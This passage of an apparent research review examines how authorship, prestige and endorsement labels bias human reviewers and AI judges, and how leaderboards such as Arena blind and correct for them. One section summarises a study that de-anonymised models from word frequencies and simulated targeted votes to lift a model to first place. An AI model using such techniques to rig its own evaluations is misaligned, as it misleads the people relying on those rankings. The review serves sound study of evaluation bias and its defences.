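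This null result does not rule out a penalty like the one for relationship advice. The figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.6 points for the gap between the human and AI labels. The upper end is roughly 0.45 standard deviations, well above the 0.26 that Festor and colleagues found.

The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Their typical estimate of the writing time was 148 minutes under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. People who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more. Perceived effort may make a story more enjoyable, but people who enjoyed it may also have assumed it took longer to write.

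The average may also hide differences between people. People with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story with the human label than one with the AI label. Among people with a high opinion of AI, that difference disappeared.

### When people follow the label and models do not

On one task, people were far more sensitive to authorship labels than AI judges were. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw the same label throughout. The average ratings of the fallacious comments were:

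| Label | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Participants rated fallacious comments about the same with an AI label as with no label, but almost a point higher with a human label.

The human label also made the ratings less accurate. Sound comments averaged about 3.8 under every label. Without a label, people rated them about 1.4 points above the fallacious ones, but under the human label the gap was only about 0.5. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, and labelling them accurately raised the ratings of the fallacious ones as much as labelling them purely human-written did.

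People may have read less carefully when they believed a human was mainly responsible. They finished in about 25 minutes on average under the two labels that put the human first, compared with 28 under the other conditions. Participants in Haverals and Martin's experiment also decided faster with labels than without, taking about 90 seconds instead of 116.

Three AI judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same comments under the same labels. Their scores were similar whatever the label, with no significant difference between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons. Nahar and colleagues conclude that label bias in judging fallacies mainly affects humans. Haverals and Martin found the opposite for literary style, where labels shifted models' judgments 2.5 times as much as people's.

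The two experiments differed in ways that could explain this. Nahar and colleagues had models score each comment separately, while Haverals and Martin had models choose between two passages with opposite labels, and labels can sway choices more than scores. Judges also have more definite grounds for assessing logic than style. The models in the fallacy experiment were newer than many of those in the literary one and may have been less swayed by labels. Testing the same models on both tasks, using both separate scores and choices for each, would show which of these differences matters.

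Scoring answers separately does not always remove the effect. All eight judges in *Label Effects* scored health answers one at a time and still trusted those labelled as human-written more. Asking for reasons before the score may help. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how AI reviewers rate research papers that disclose AI assistance and found no evidence of a penalty, with disclosure changing ratings by between −0.07 and +0.13 points.

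Three reviewers rated papers credited to AI agents or AI authors 0.09 to 0.14 points lower when they gave only a rating, though none of these differences was significant after correction. When the same reviewers wrote a full review first, the differences were between −0.04 and +0.03. Writing the review first may have tied the rating more closely to the paper's content. The judges studied by Marioriyad and colleagues and by Haverals and Martin instead chose first and explained afterwards.

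## Work credited to experts and prestigious institutions

The label "human" or "AI" identifies only the kind of author, while the name of a scientist or university also carries a reputation. The best evidence on how that reputation affects judgments comes from peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. Some journals show reviewers the authors' names, and others hide them.

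### One paper under different names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had reviewers assess a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Both men worked at Chapman University, so the names differed in fame but not in institution. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

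The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers, and 534 of them wrote reviews. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, because the name could not have influenced their decision to take part:

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
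| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17. The experiment found both a bonus and a penalty, but about 100 reviews per group were too few to show which was larger. The first-round decision matters greatly to an author because 93% of papers that get past that round at this journal are eventually published there.

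A reviewer who cannot check everything may reasonably expect better work from Smith. But the names also changed whether reviewers agreed that the data supported the conclusions, which they could check against the manuscript. About a fifth of those who saw Inoua's name agreed, compared with just over a third of those who saw no name and about three fifths of those who saw Smith's. This looks like a halo effect, although reviewers who did not check the analysis may have been guessing here too.

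Reputation can distort the final decision even when each reviewer uses it sensibly. If three reviewers each give some weight to Smith's record, and the editor does the same after reading their reviews, Smith's reputation affects the decision four times.

Researchers were also more willing to review for the famous author, as the Matthew effect would predict. Among those who replied, 38.5% accepted an invitation that named Smith, 30.7% accepted an anonymous one and 28.5% accepted one that named Inoua. Reviewers who had seen Inoua's name in the invitation were milder than those who first saw it on the manuscript, and among them the penalty relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. At a journal whose invitations name the author, an unknown researcher may therefore face a smaller penalty than the 17-point figure suggests.

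The experiment used one paper and one pair of names, and few authors are as famous as Smith. Reviewers also disagreed about the paper even when it was anonymous, so a name could easily sway the verdict.

### Hiding names across many papers

In 1991, the economist Rebecca Blank published a broader test, a randomised trial of blind and named review across submissions to the *American Economic Review*, so the results did not depend on one paper or one celebrity. Howell, Wang and colleagues note in *Prestige over merit* (2026) that hiding the names significantly lowered acceptance rates for authors at highly ranked institutions.

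*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading computer science conferences, covering 21,535 papers. Newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after the analysis adjusted for each conference's size, age and reputation. However, the conferences chose their own review policies, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

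*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* examined human reviewers' ratings of abstracts and found little sign that an author's country or institution mattered. This is compatible with the result for Smith and Inoua, who shared an institution. A university employs many researchers whose work varies widely, so its name is weaker evidence about any one paper than a laureate's name is. In the weighted estimate, this makes *t* larger and the gap between the averages smaller, and both changes shrink the label effect.

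### GPT-4o-mini as editor and reviewer

Howell and colleagues tested whether a university's name affects an AI judge. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. The model acted as an editor and as a reviewer in separate requests. As an editor, it scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a reviewer, it scored the paper, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject it.

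The researchers invented 40 authors, whose names suggested different genders and ethnic backgrounds, and paired each with four real universities, two of high prestige (Harvard and Stanford) and two of low prestige (Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus). They ran every combination 50 times in each of the five tasks and added a small blind condition, which gave 402,500 responses in total. GPT-4o-mini could initially name who had written six of the ten papers, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

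The headline result is that naming an author cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points. Strictly, that figure applies to a white man at a high-prestige university, the reference case in the statistical model. The model's other estimates imply these changes from the blind condition for a white male author:

| Outcome | High-prestige university | Low-prestige university |
|---|---|---|
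| Editor's quality score | +1.3% | +0.3% |
| Reviewer's quality score | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| Reviewer's rejection rate | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |

Howell and colleagues found a penalty for low-prestige universities only in comparison with Harvard and Stanford. The author from a low-prestige university did slightly better than under blind review. This may be because any name makes a paper look more complete, or because the extra line in the prompt matters by itself. A placebo line could have separated these explanations.

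The blind baseline is also weak because it contains only 500 reviews per task. Of these, 41 (8.2%) recommended rejection, compared with the 33 or 34 expected at the whole experiment's average of 6.7%. A sample that small has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so chance could explain the 1.7-point drop. The paper reports a much smaller standard error, 0.35 points, because it groups responses by author name. This puts all the blind reviews in a single group, and the method can badly understate uncertainty when one side of a comparison has only one group.

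The comparison between universities is much firmer, since each level of prestige has 40,000 responses per task. But the researchers also ran many tests on subgroups. With 65 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 96%. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest to be below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a result fails. The main results for prestige and its interaction with gender or race were:

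| Finding | Size | Survived correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower editor scores at low-prestige universities, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| The same, biological sciences | −1.1% | Yes |
| The same, social sciences | −1.7% | Yes |
| Lower reviewer scores at low-prestige universities, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| The same, biological sciences | −1.1% | No |
| Gender gap in reviewer scores, low-prestige minus high-prestige | −0.6% | Yes |
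| Gender gap in rejections, low-prestige minus high-prestige | +1.6 points | Yes |
| Black–white gap in rejections, low-prestige minus high-prestige | −1.2 points | No |

Women fared worse relative to men at low-prestige universities than at high-prestige ones, but neither gender gap was significant on its own after correction for multiple testing. The 1.7-point drop and the overall 0.5-point rise in rejections for low-prestige universities were not corrected in this way, and the rise was only just significant (*p* = 0.045).

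The effects on scores are small. A 1% penalty takes 0.8 points off a paper that would otherwise score 80 out of 100. Every paper had already passed review at *PNAS*, though, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also argue that the effect must be bias, because prestige carried no information about identical texts. But the model had no information showing that the texts were identical. Their test of a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, gives a stronger reason for concern. When it generated 8,000 CVs for the invented authors, it gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. If GPT-4o-mini links prestige to research quality in a similarly mistaken way, its use of prestige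 is inaccurate statistical discrimination. The CVs are not enough to establish this, because they record tenure rather than research quality and a different model generated them.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, found that other AI reviewers also strongly favour highly ranked affiliations. According to Howell and colleagues, that audit covered nine models reviewing machine-learning papers, and some biases that were faint in the printed ratings showed more clearly in the probabilities behind them. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to a rating of 6 and 30% to a 7. If a label changes these to 55% and 45%, the most likely rating is still 6, so an auditor who looks only at the printed number would miss the rise in the average from 6.3 to 6.45.

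### Why a low-prestige label can cost more than a high-prestige label adds

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Of these papers, 25 had been rejected and 25 came from each of three levels of acceptance. The models scored each paper from 0 to 10, with or without a sentence saying that it came from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution".

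| Judge | "World-leading lab" | "Lesser-known institution" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.72 |

All the changes are statistically significant. Identical papers scored nearly a full point apart depending on which of the two labels they carried. The low-prestige label changed scores more than anything else the researchers tried. Rewriting a paper's claims in cautious language lowered scores by 0.39 points, and a confident rebuttal with no new evidence raised them by 0.53.

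The penalty was about twice the bonus for GPT 5.1 and 2.9 times the bonus when the two judges' results were averaged. It was more than four times the bonus, as Wang and colleagues write, only for Gemini.

They conclude that AI reviewers lower scores for obscure institutions more than they raise them for famous ones, but the asymmetry may depend on the judge's default estimate of quality when there is no label. Under the weighted estimate, a label moves the score in proportion to the difference between the labelled source's expected quality and that default. The penalty would be 2.9 times the bonus if the default lay about three quarters of the way from the lesser-known institution to the world-leading lab. A polished machine-learning paper might well raise the default close to the level of a strong lab, in which case the "world-leading" label would add little.

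The wording may also be unbalanced, since "lesser-known" could be a stronger criticism than "world-leading" is praise. A judge may also treat the mention of an institution's obscurity as a hint to be strict. The paper uses the labels inconsistently too, with a figure caption calling them "flagship laboratory" and "small team". Adding a label such as "a typical university" would help. If that also lowered scores, the judge's default expectation would be a likely reason.

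The shifts appeared at every level of paper quality, which Wang and colleagues present as a sign of a fundamental flaw. But the weighted estimate would also produce shifts at every level, because its label effect is the same size however good the text seems.

Human reviewers changed their recommendations at least as much for Smith's name as for Inoua's, and GPT-4o-mini gave even low-prestige universities slightly higher scores than the blind baseline, so a larger penalty is not a general rule. The name "Bridgewater State University" can lower a score only if the model associates it with weaker research, whereas the label "lesser-known institution" explicitly describes a low reputation.

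### Invented CVs and famous names

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models rate abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 500 abstracts, the researchers added an invented CV that made the first author look either distinguished or undistinguished. For another 1,000, which had no author listed, they added a famous researcher's name.

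Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them, though the pattern differed by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral reacted most to weak CVs but showed no significant response to strong ones. Llama 3 70B raised its scores most for strong CVs, and Llama 3 8B showed no significant response to weak ones.

The method probably exaggerates the shifts. Many abstracts already scored 5, the maximum, on several criteria, so for the detailed analysis Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases only among the lowest-scoring abstracts and for decreases only among the highest-scoring ones. Some abstracts get extreme scores because a particular prompt happens to suit them or not, and almost any change to the prompt would move those scores back toward the average. The models gave identical scores when the researchers repeated the experiment, but the repeat used the same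 prompts, so the problem remains. Adding a CV with no bearing on the author's ability would have shown how much of the shift came from selecting abstracts with extreme scores.

Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they have learned more about authors and institutions. That could explain reactions to famous names, but it is less convincing for the CVs, which supplied the relevant facts in the prompt. Four models from three developers are also too few to isolate the effect of size.

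### When an expert endorses an answer

A judge can also be told that an expert other than the author endorses the work. The "expert" label swayed GPT-4o in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, but that label did not distinguish levels of expertise. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the level in *Who Endorsed It?* They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B." The supposed endorser had one of four levels of expertise and backed either the right answer or a wrong one.

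The influence of an endorsement generally grew with the endorser's rank. The clearest example is a small DeepSeek-R1 model on medical exam questions, where it scored 54.3% with no endorsement:

| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorser was right | Accuracy when the endorser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
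| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The model almost always chose the answer a physician endorsed, whether it was right or wrong. Its confidence was also higher when the physician endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement. When a first-year student endorsed an answer, accuracy fell even if the student was right, perhaps because the model treated a beginner's choice as evidence against that answer.

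This deference can help or hurt, depending on how often the expert is right, although Mammen and colleagues treat it as a vulnerability. The figures in the table imply that the model does better with the physician's opinion than without it if the physician is right more than 48% of the time. If the physician is right 90% of the time, the model's accuracy would be about 85%.

Qwen 2.5 14B followed this pattern less closely. It scored 52.3% on the same medical questions without an endorsement. Its accuracy rose by 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, but by only 6 when the student endorsed the right one. Accuracy fell as the rank of the person endorsing a wrong answer increased, but with a physician it was still only 6 points below the baseline. The extra line itself seems to have changed how this model answered. Adding a line with no endorsement could have tested this.

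The researchers were surprised that models yielded most often on mathematics, which has objective answers. A simple explanation is that the models had little evidence of their own, which would make it reasonable to defer to a professor. Without help, they scored between 18% and 36% on these five-option questions, where guessing would give 20%.

The paper also reports that models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others. But the researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without letting it write out any reasoning, so the result cannot show whether reasoning protects a model from a bad endorsement.

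### Changing the model's internal activations

Mammen and colleagues also intervened inside the models, which gives better causal evidence than the attention measurements in *Label Effects*. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, its activations. The researchers wrote correct answers to the same questions in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, without saying who had written them. For each layer, they then calculated

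*v* = mean activation for expert-style answers − mean activation for novice-style answers

The resulting steering vector is a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes expert from novice writing. The researchers subtracted it while the models answered medical questions that came with a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. Accuracy moved back toward what it had been without the endorsement. Adding the vector made endorsements from people with little expertise more persuasive. The intervention worked best in roughly the middle third of the layers.

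The vector came from writing style, yet it changed how the models responded to a job title. This suggests that the models represent an expert-sounding style and an expert job title in partly the same way. If so, a confident, technical style would still have a similar influence after job titles were removed.

Subtracting the vector as a remedy might also make a model ignore experts who are right, and the paper reports the recovery only when the endorsement was wrong. A useful correction would have to reduce the damage from bad advice by more than it reduces the benefit from good advice. Mammen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and much larger ones may respond differently.

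### When status has little effect or counts against someone

Prestige matters less in some decisions. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked models to rate the likelihood of a death sentence in an invented case where the expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. The university changed the average rating by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 1.5 in earlier research on people. Each average came from about ten answers, and individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9, so these differences may be noise.

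In another of Liu's cases, the models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation for the same discrimination when the company was prestigious rather than ordinary. This may be because prestige implied that the company could afford more. A good reputation can therefore make a judgment harsher if it suggests wealth or greater responsibility.

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models act as a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one person. Most models chose PhD candidates over tenured professors, and the three large commercial models favoured people from poorer countries. These preferences appeared only when the models had to choose. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request. The models were deciding who should receive help, so the results do not show that they rate a PhD candidate's work more highly.

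### From universities to AI labs

None of these experiments credited an output to an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from the brand-name experiments by Popov and by Saraf and colleagues, in which a model's name could raise or lower scores depending on the judge and the text. Prestige biased reviews of papers in a more consistent direction, probably because everyone agrees that Harvard ranks above Bridgewater State. The ranking of AI labs can change within months, and a judge's training data may predate the current ranking.

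Descriptions of reputation should carry over to AI outputs more easily than names do. A judge can respond to "world-leading lab" without knowing a particular lab, so a product page or prompt that credits an output to "a leading AI lab" could plausibly have a similar effect. The size of that effect is harder to predict, because Wang and colleagues' labels described the source of a research paper, and a short answer or a piece of code may be easier to check than a paper.

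The weighted estimate gives one reason to expect a model's name to have a stronger effect than a university's. One model's outputs on one kind of task probably vary less than an entire university's papers, so the model's name is better evidence about the next output. In that respect, a model's name is more like Smith's than Harvard's. But names changed scores only slightly in Popov's experiments, so the judges either did not reason this way or saw little difference between the brands.

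The endorsements tested by Mammen and colleagues are more like an outside expert vouching for an AI's answer than a lab vouching for its own model. Unlike the physician in the exam questions, the lab has an interest in the verdict, so a careful evaluator would trust it less. The study did not vary the endorser's interests, so its results cannot show whether models also trust an interested endorser less.

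A direct test would show judges the same outputs labeled with a famous lab's name, an invented lab's name, a description such as "a leading AI lab" or an uninformative placebo, and also with no label. It would need judge models from several developers, including the famous lab, because a judge could react to its own maker's name for reasons unrelated to prestige. Adding an endorsement from either the lab or an independent expert would show whether judges discount praise from a source with something to gain.

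## Effects on model rankings, and what blinding can fix

A label that changes only a few verdicts can still reorder a leaderboard, because the leading models are often close together. Elo-style ratings convert each system's Bradley–Terry strength *s* into 400·log₁₀(*s*), plus a constant that sets where the scale starts. The odds that system *i* beats system *j* are *s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ, so the gap between their ratings depends only on *p*, the probability that *i* wins:

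rating gap = 400·log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Two equally good systems each win half of their comparisons, so the rating gap between them is zero. If a label raises one system's share of wins to 55%, its odds of winning become 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and it appears to be 35 rating points better.

A verdict shift rate converts to a rating gap in the same way. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels "expert" and "unknown source", GPT-4o's choices moved by 18 percentage points. If two systems were equally good, each would win 59% of the time with the better label and 41% with the worse one. A system that always carried the better label would appear 63 rating points ahead.

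Both figures are illustrations, since no leaderboard labels one model an expert and the other unknown. The 18-point shift is also an average over 100 pairs, so it may be larger for closely matched answers.

Even so, the illustrations are large compared with actual gaps. In September 2026, Arena listed the best text models for their cost, led by these five:

| Model | Rating | Gap to the first |
|---|---|---|
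| Claude Fable 5 | 1506 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1505 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1500 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1493 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1475 | 31 |

A 35-point bonus would lift the fifth model above the first. The list leaves out models that cost more without scoring higher, so the full ranking may be even more crowded. With a gap of 31 points, the better model wins only about 54% of the time.

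The same bonus produces fewer extra wins when the systems are unequal. For a system that already wins 80% of its comparisons, a 35-point bonus raises that share to only 83%. To compare label effects across pairs of systems, evaluators should therefore convert them to rating points first.

### When the bias cancels

Let *β* be a model's true rating and *γ* the number of points that its label adds. If the two simply add up, the leaderboard shows

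apparent gap = (*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ) + (*γ*ᵢ − *γ*ⱼ)

When every model always appears under its own name, the votes depend only on the sum *β* + *γ*. No statistical method can then separate a model's quality from the effect of its name, however many votes there are.

Labels do not bias a ranking if they affect every model's scores equally. Marking every output on a leaderboard "AI-generated" may lower absolute scores, but it will not change the order unless the label lowers some models' scores more than others'.

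Randomly assigned labels also work, because each model gets the good and bad labels equally often, but they slightly compress the ranking. Suppose one model is truly 100 points better than another, and the labels randomly widen or narrow that gap by 63 points. The better model then wins 72% of comparisons when the labels favor it and 55% when they favor its opponent. The average is just under 64%, which corresponds to a gap of 97 points. Most of the labels would have to be false, though, so random labeling suits an experiment better than a public leaderboard.

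Collecting more votes reduces random error in a rating gap but does not remove a persistent label effect. For two closely matched models, the standard error of the gap is about 347/√*n* points after *n* comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a 35-point gap could easily be chance. With 10,000, the 95% interval around the same gap runs from 28 to 42 points, so it looks well established even if it comes entirely from the label effect.

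### How Arena hides names

Arena reveals the two models' names as soon as the visitor has voted, and only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. A model can still give its name in a reply, so Arena also discards votes on conversations that mention model names, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025).

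Anonymity leaves other influences on the vote, and Arena adjusts for some of them statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the replies to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in model strength + *γ*·(difference in style)

Their main style measure was the difference in length between two replies divided by their combined length, so replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and replies of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. They also counted headers, lists and bold text, but length had the largest effect. With these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

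This method can separate style from strength because a model's replies vary in length, but it could not separate the effect of the model's name, which is the same on every reply. It may also correct too much, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a reply may be longer for a good reason, such as a worked explanation.

Arena had to make a similar correction in 2026. Since March, it has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a chosen model, into battles between two randomly selected models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that models had an advantage in these battles if they came from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Voters also favoured the model on the left. Arena added a term to correct for each bias when it began counting these votes in May.

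The advantage for the same company may not be a label effect. Users may have picked that company because they like how its models write, or its models may be better at continuing a conversation that one of them started. Some users may also have recognised the style of the model they had just been using. The correction uses a single term for all companies, so it removes only the average advantage, and a company whose models benefit more than average would keep some of its advantage.

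### Recognising a model from its text

Blinding fails to the extent that evaluators can tell which model wrote an anonymous reply. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model. In the 2025 study of leaderboard manipulation, asking "Who are you?" identified each of seven models more than 90% of the time. However, the answers usually gave only the family name, such as Llama, and Arena's filter would have discarded votes from those conversations.

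The researchers also identified models without asking them to name themselves. For each of many prompts, they collected 50 replies from each of 22 models. They then trained a simple classifier for each prompt and model to distinguish that model's replies from a mixture of the other models' replies. Using only the frequency of each word, the classifiers correctly classified 92% to 96% of replies to English prompts. Using only the number of words in each reply, they correctly classified 67% to 78%. With the best prompts, which included mathematics, programming and questions in languages other than English, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

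These figures overstate how reliably someone could name the author of a random reply. Half of the replies in each test came from the target model, so guessing would have scored 50%. On a site with 22 equally common models, 1 reply in 22 would come from the target. If a classifier were right 95% of the time on both kinds of reply, only 47% of the replies it attributed to the target would come from it.

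That is still enough to manipulate the ranking. The researchers simulated a manipulator who votes for the target model whenever the classifier flags it. Moving an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took about 700 votes, and moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took about 3,100. Because the target seldom appears, the manipulator would have had to submit roughly 45,000 and 206,000 prompts, respectively, to cast those votes. Arena worked with the researchers on defences such as login requirements, and at the time knew of no such attack on its actual ranking.

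The experiment shows that the text contains enough information to identify the source, but not that voters use it, because ordinary voters don't count a model's words or choose prompts to expose it. AI judges may not use this information well either, since the ten models that Bai and colleagues asked to guess the author of a text did no better than chance.

A wrong guess can also bias a verdict. Those ten models nearly always guessed GPT or Claude, so a judge that favors work it attributes to Claude might favor another model's work by mistake. This would add noise to the ranking rather than consistently help Claude, unless the judge attributed Claude's own texts to Claude more often than it did other models' texts.

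Evaluators could reduce the clues by having another model rewrite every output in a uniform style, as Chae and colleagues did with research proposals. But rewriting can add or remove errors, and it erases differences in clarity that the evaluation may be meant to measure.

### What "double-blind" evaluation hides

In August 2026, Google and several partners announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary AI model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators included AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent audits of AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which ran a separate test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

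The "blinding" meant that Google could not see the test questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. OpenMined made the software that coordinated the test.

Both sides sent their material to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so each side can check that software before sending anything. Each side then approves the other's code. If part of the code is secret, the software is meant to confirm that this part calls only approved functions that cannot send data out.

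The pilot fell short of this design in some ways. Google's model used proprietary components, so the partners could not inspect or restrict all of the model's code, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to place some trust in the company whose model it was testing.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an effort to keep test questions out of future training. It compares a leaked question to an exam that a student sees in advance. Unlike a label, a leaked question distorts scores by changing what the model writes.

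The term "double-blind" is questionable here because it already has another meaning. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the drug. In double-blind peer review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The AVERI staff who graded Gemini's answers knew they were testing Gemini, so the evaluation was not blind in the sense that matters for label effects. An earlier paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), used the more accurate name "mutual privacy" for this kind of two-way secrecy.

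It is unknown whether knowing Google's name affected AVERI's grades. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, with no published score. Taking no payment removes one reason for leniency, but a grader's opinion of Google could still have influenced borderline cases.

The two kinds of blinding are compatible. After decrypting the answers, one AVERI employee could have removed any identifying details and mixed in answers from other models before colleagues graded them. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of security tests of AI agents, two reviewers classified 96 requests without knowing the model, the type of attack, the defence or any earlier grade, and they agreed on all 96. This shows that blind grading is practical when the criteria are clear, although the researchers had selected requests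 that were clear enough to interpret. Nobody graded the same requests with those details visible, so the study doesn't show whether blinding improved the grades.

Neither kind of blinding prevents selective reporting, which can inflate a model's rating even when evaluators don't know the model's name. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Arena and published the best result. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average.

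### Comparing remedies for AI judges

Removing the label is the best-supported remedy, because a judge cannot react to a name it does not have. Evaluators have to remove it from filenames, document metadata and headers as well as the prompt. They should also check whether the system prompt includes the judge's own name, since Lehr and colleagues found that this changes which products it favours. Blinding does not remove any preference a judge has for a model's style, which had a larger effect than the brand name for two of Popov's three judges.

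Label-swap audits measure label bias and can also reduce it. If the evaluator judges every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and averages the results, each output gets the benefit of each label once. This doubles the number of judgments.

An audit needs more pairs than one might expect. Suppose that swapping the labels changes 20% of verdicts, for a net shift of 10 percentage points. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. For two equally good models, that range corresponds to an apparent gap of 5 to 65 rating points. Using 400 pairs would halve the width of the interval for the net shift.

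Auditors should also run each comparison with the outputs in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. A better judge reduces this kind of bias but does not remove it.

Reading a judge's explanations can't replace swapping the labels, because a judge that mentions the label may still be influenced by it. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, two judges that mentioned the dates on the texts still shifted by 37 and 32 points toward the newer text.

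**Telling judges to ignore the label** is easy, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites earlier work in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt warned against them. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar problem with judges' opinions. Even when judges were told to rate an argument's persuasiveness regardless of whether they agreed with it, a bare assertion that matched a judge's beliefs could score higher than a well-made argument against those beliefs.

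The UIUC Conversational AI Lab, which ran that study, reports that none of four prompts fixed the bias on harmful claims and misinformation. Telling the judge to set its own views aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. This is only indirect evidence about labels, because a belief learned in training may be harder to set aside than a label in the prompt.

More specific warnings seem to work better. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judges checked documents for outdated content using an incomplete record. They missed faults that the record left out, even though the texts revealed them. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as less authoritative, helped Gemini and GPT-5.5 recover most or all of the catches they had lost. Claude recovered seven of its eight lost catches, although this was not statistically significant. Gemma improved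 least and never caught more than 5 of the 24 faults.

This warning described a real defect, and the judges could check the texts for themselves. An instruction to "ignore the author's name" gives them nothing similar to check. The judges also seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two case by case. A similar warning could therefore make a judge discard an informative label.

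**Recording evidence before choosing** has produced the largest measured improvement. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and support each note with quotations. The judges could not change the notes afterwards. They then used only these notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and added up the scores to reach a verdict.

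The researchers compared this with asking for a verdict directly and with asking the judge to consider the same four criteria without locked notes. Judges first compared two summaries under false labels and then learned the true ones. The table shows how often they changed their verdict:

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria only | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
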